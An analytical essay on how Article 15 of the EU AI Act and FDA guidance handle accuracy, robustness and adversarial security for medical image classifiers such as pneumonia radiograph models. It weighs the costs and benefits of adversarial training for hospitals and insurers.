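Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) points out that the article names no measures, tests or acceptable values. A manufacturer cannot tell from the article whether a pneumonia classifier should withstand a change of one grey level, a new scanner or both.

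The rules do not yet apply to medical devices. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act and was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, it postponed the date for AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Lawmakers rejected a proposal to exempt such devices from the Act's direct high-risk requirements, so manufacturers will have to meet these as well as the existing Medical Device Regulation. Mondaq's *Life Sciences Outlook 2026* explains that these requirements cover devices that need assessment by an outside body, and that the European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify where the older rules already give enough protection.

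Technical standards are supposed to fill in the missing detail, and a manufacturer that follows an official one can presume that it complies. But European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the rest.

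Tamponi and colleagues argue that a single general standard for robustness could not work, because a test has to specify what should stay stable and under which changes, and both depend on the use. They compare two published studies, one that tested a kidney cancer classifier with six kinds of adversarial attack and one that trained a tuberculosis classifier on radiographs from China and tested it on radiographs from the United States. They propose general standards for shared principles, more specific ones for each field, and a regularly updated collection of recommended tests.

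The argument is convincing, but the example supports it less well. It presents tampering as a plausible risk for the tissue images and a change of population as the risk for the radiographs, but this mainly reflects what the two studies tested. A radiograph classifier faces either risk or both, depending on who supplies the images. For a hospital that reads its own radiographs, a suitable test would measure sensitivity, false alarms and calibration at the chosen threshold, both on local images and after ordinary changes of exposure and contrast. A test for an insurer would also include adversarial attacks.

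The Act also requires manufacturers to monitor their systems after release. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* proposes that they track drift, calibration, missed cases, false alarms, and how often doctors override the system.

In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration issued draft guidance on AI-enabled devices that covers performance in different groups of patients, monitoring after release, and inputs crafted to mislead the model. Separate guidance from December 2024 lets manufacturers seek advance approval for specified later changes, such as retraining, instead of applying again for each one.

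### Adversarial robustness as a security requirement

Adversarial training may be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve a classifier's performance at new hospitals. Protection against tampering is a separate goal, and Article 15 treats it as one, since its cybersecurity provisions list adversarial examples among the attacks to address. A system that pays claims based on submitted radiographs needs this protection even if it performs well on unaltered images.

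Average accuracy under attack is a poor measure of security, because an attacker who can choose which images to submit will pick those on which the attack works. A security requirement should therefore state the perturbation budget, what the attacker knows and how many attempts the system allows. Testers should design the attack for the classifier being tested and its defences.

Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how often images are tampered with. Mouton and colleagues found that it raised accuracy on tampered PneumoniaMNIST images from about 0% to about 74%, and that it lowered accuracy on untampered images by 2 to 12 percentage points across their five datasets. If all errors are equally harmful, a 74-point gain with a 2-point loss reduces total errors only when more than about 2.6% of images are tampered with. With a 12-point loss, the threshold is about 14%.

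A hospital that reads its own radiographs is very unlikely to reach even the lower figure, and each point of accuracy it loses may mean missed pneumonia. Tampering with images sent to an insurer could increase quickly once someone finds a method that works, because the method can be reused on many claims. A fraudulent claim may also cost more than an honest error that a doctor later corrects. The insurer could require the digital fingerprints that Finlayson and colleagues propose, which don't reduce accuracy. Adversarial training would then matter mainly for images without a valid fingerprint.
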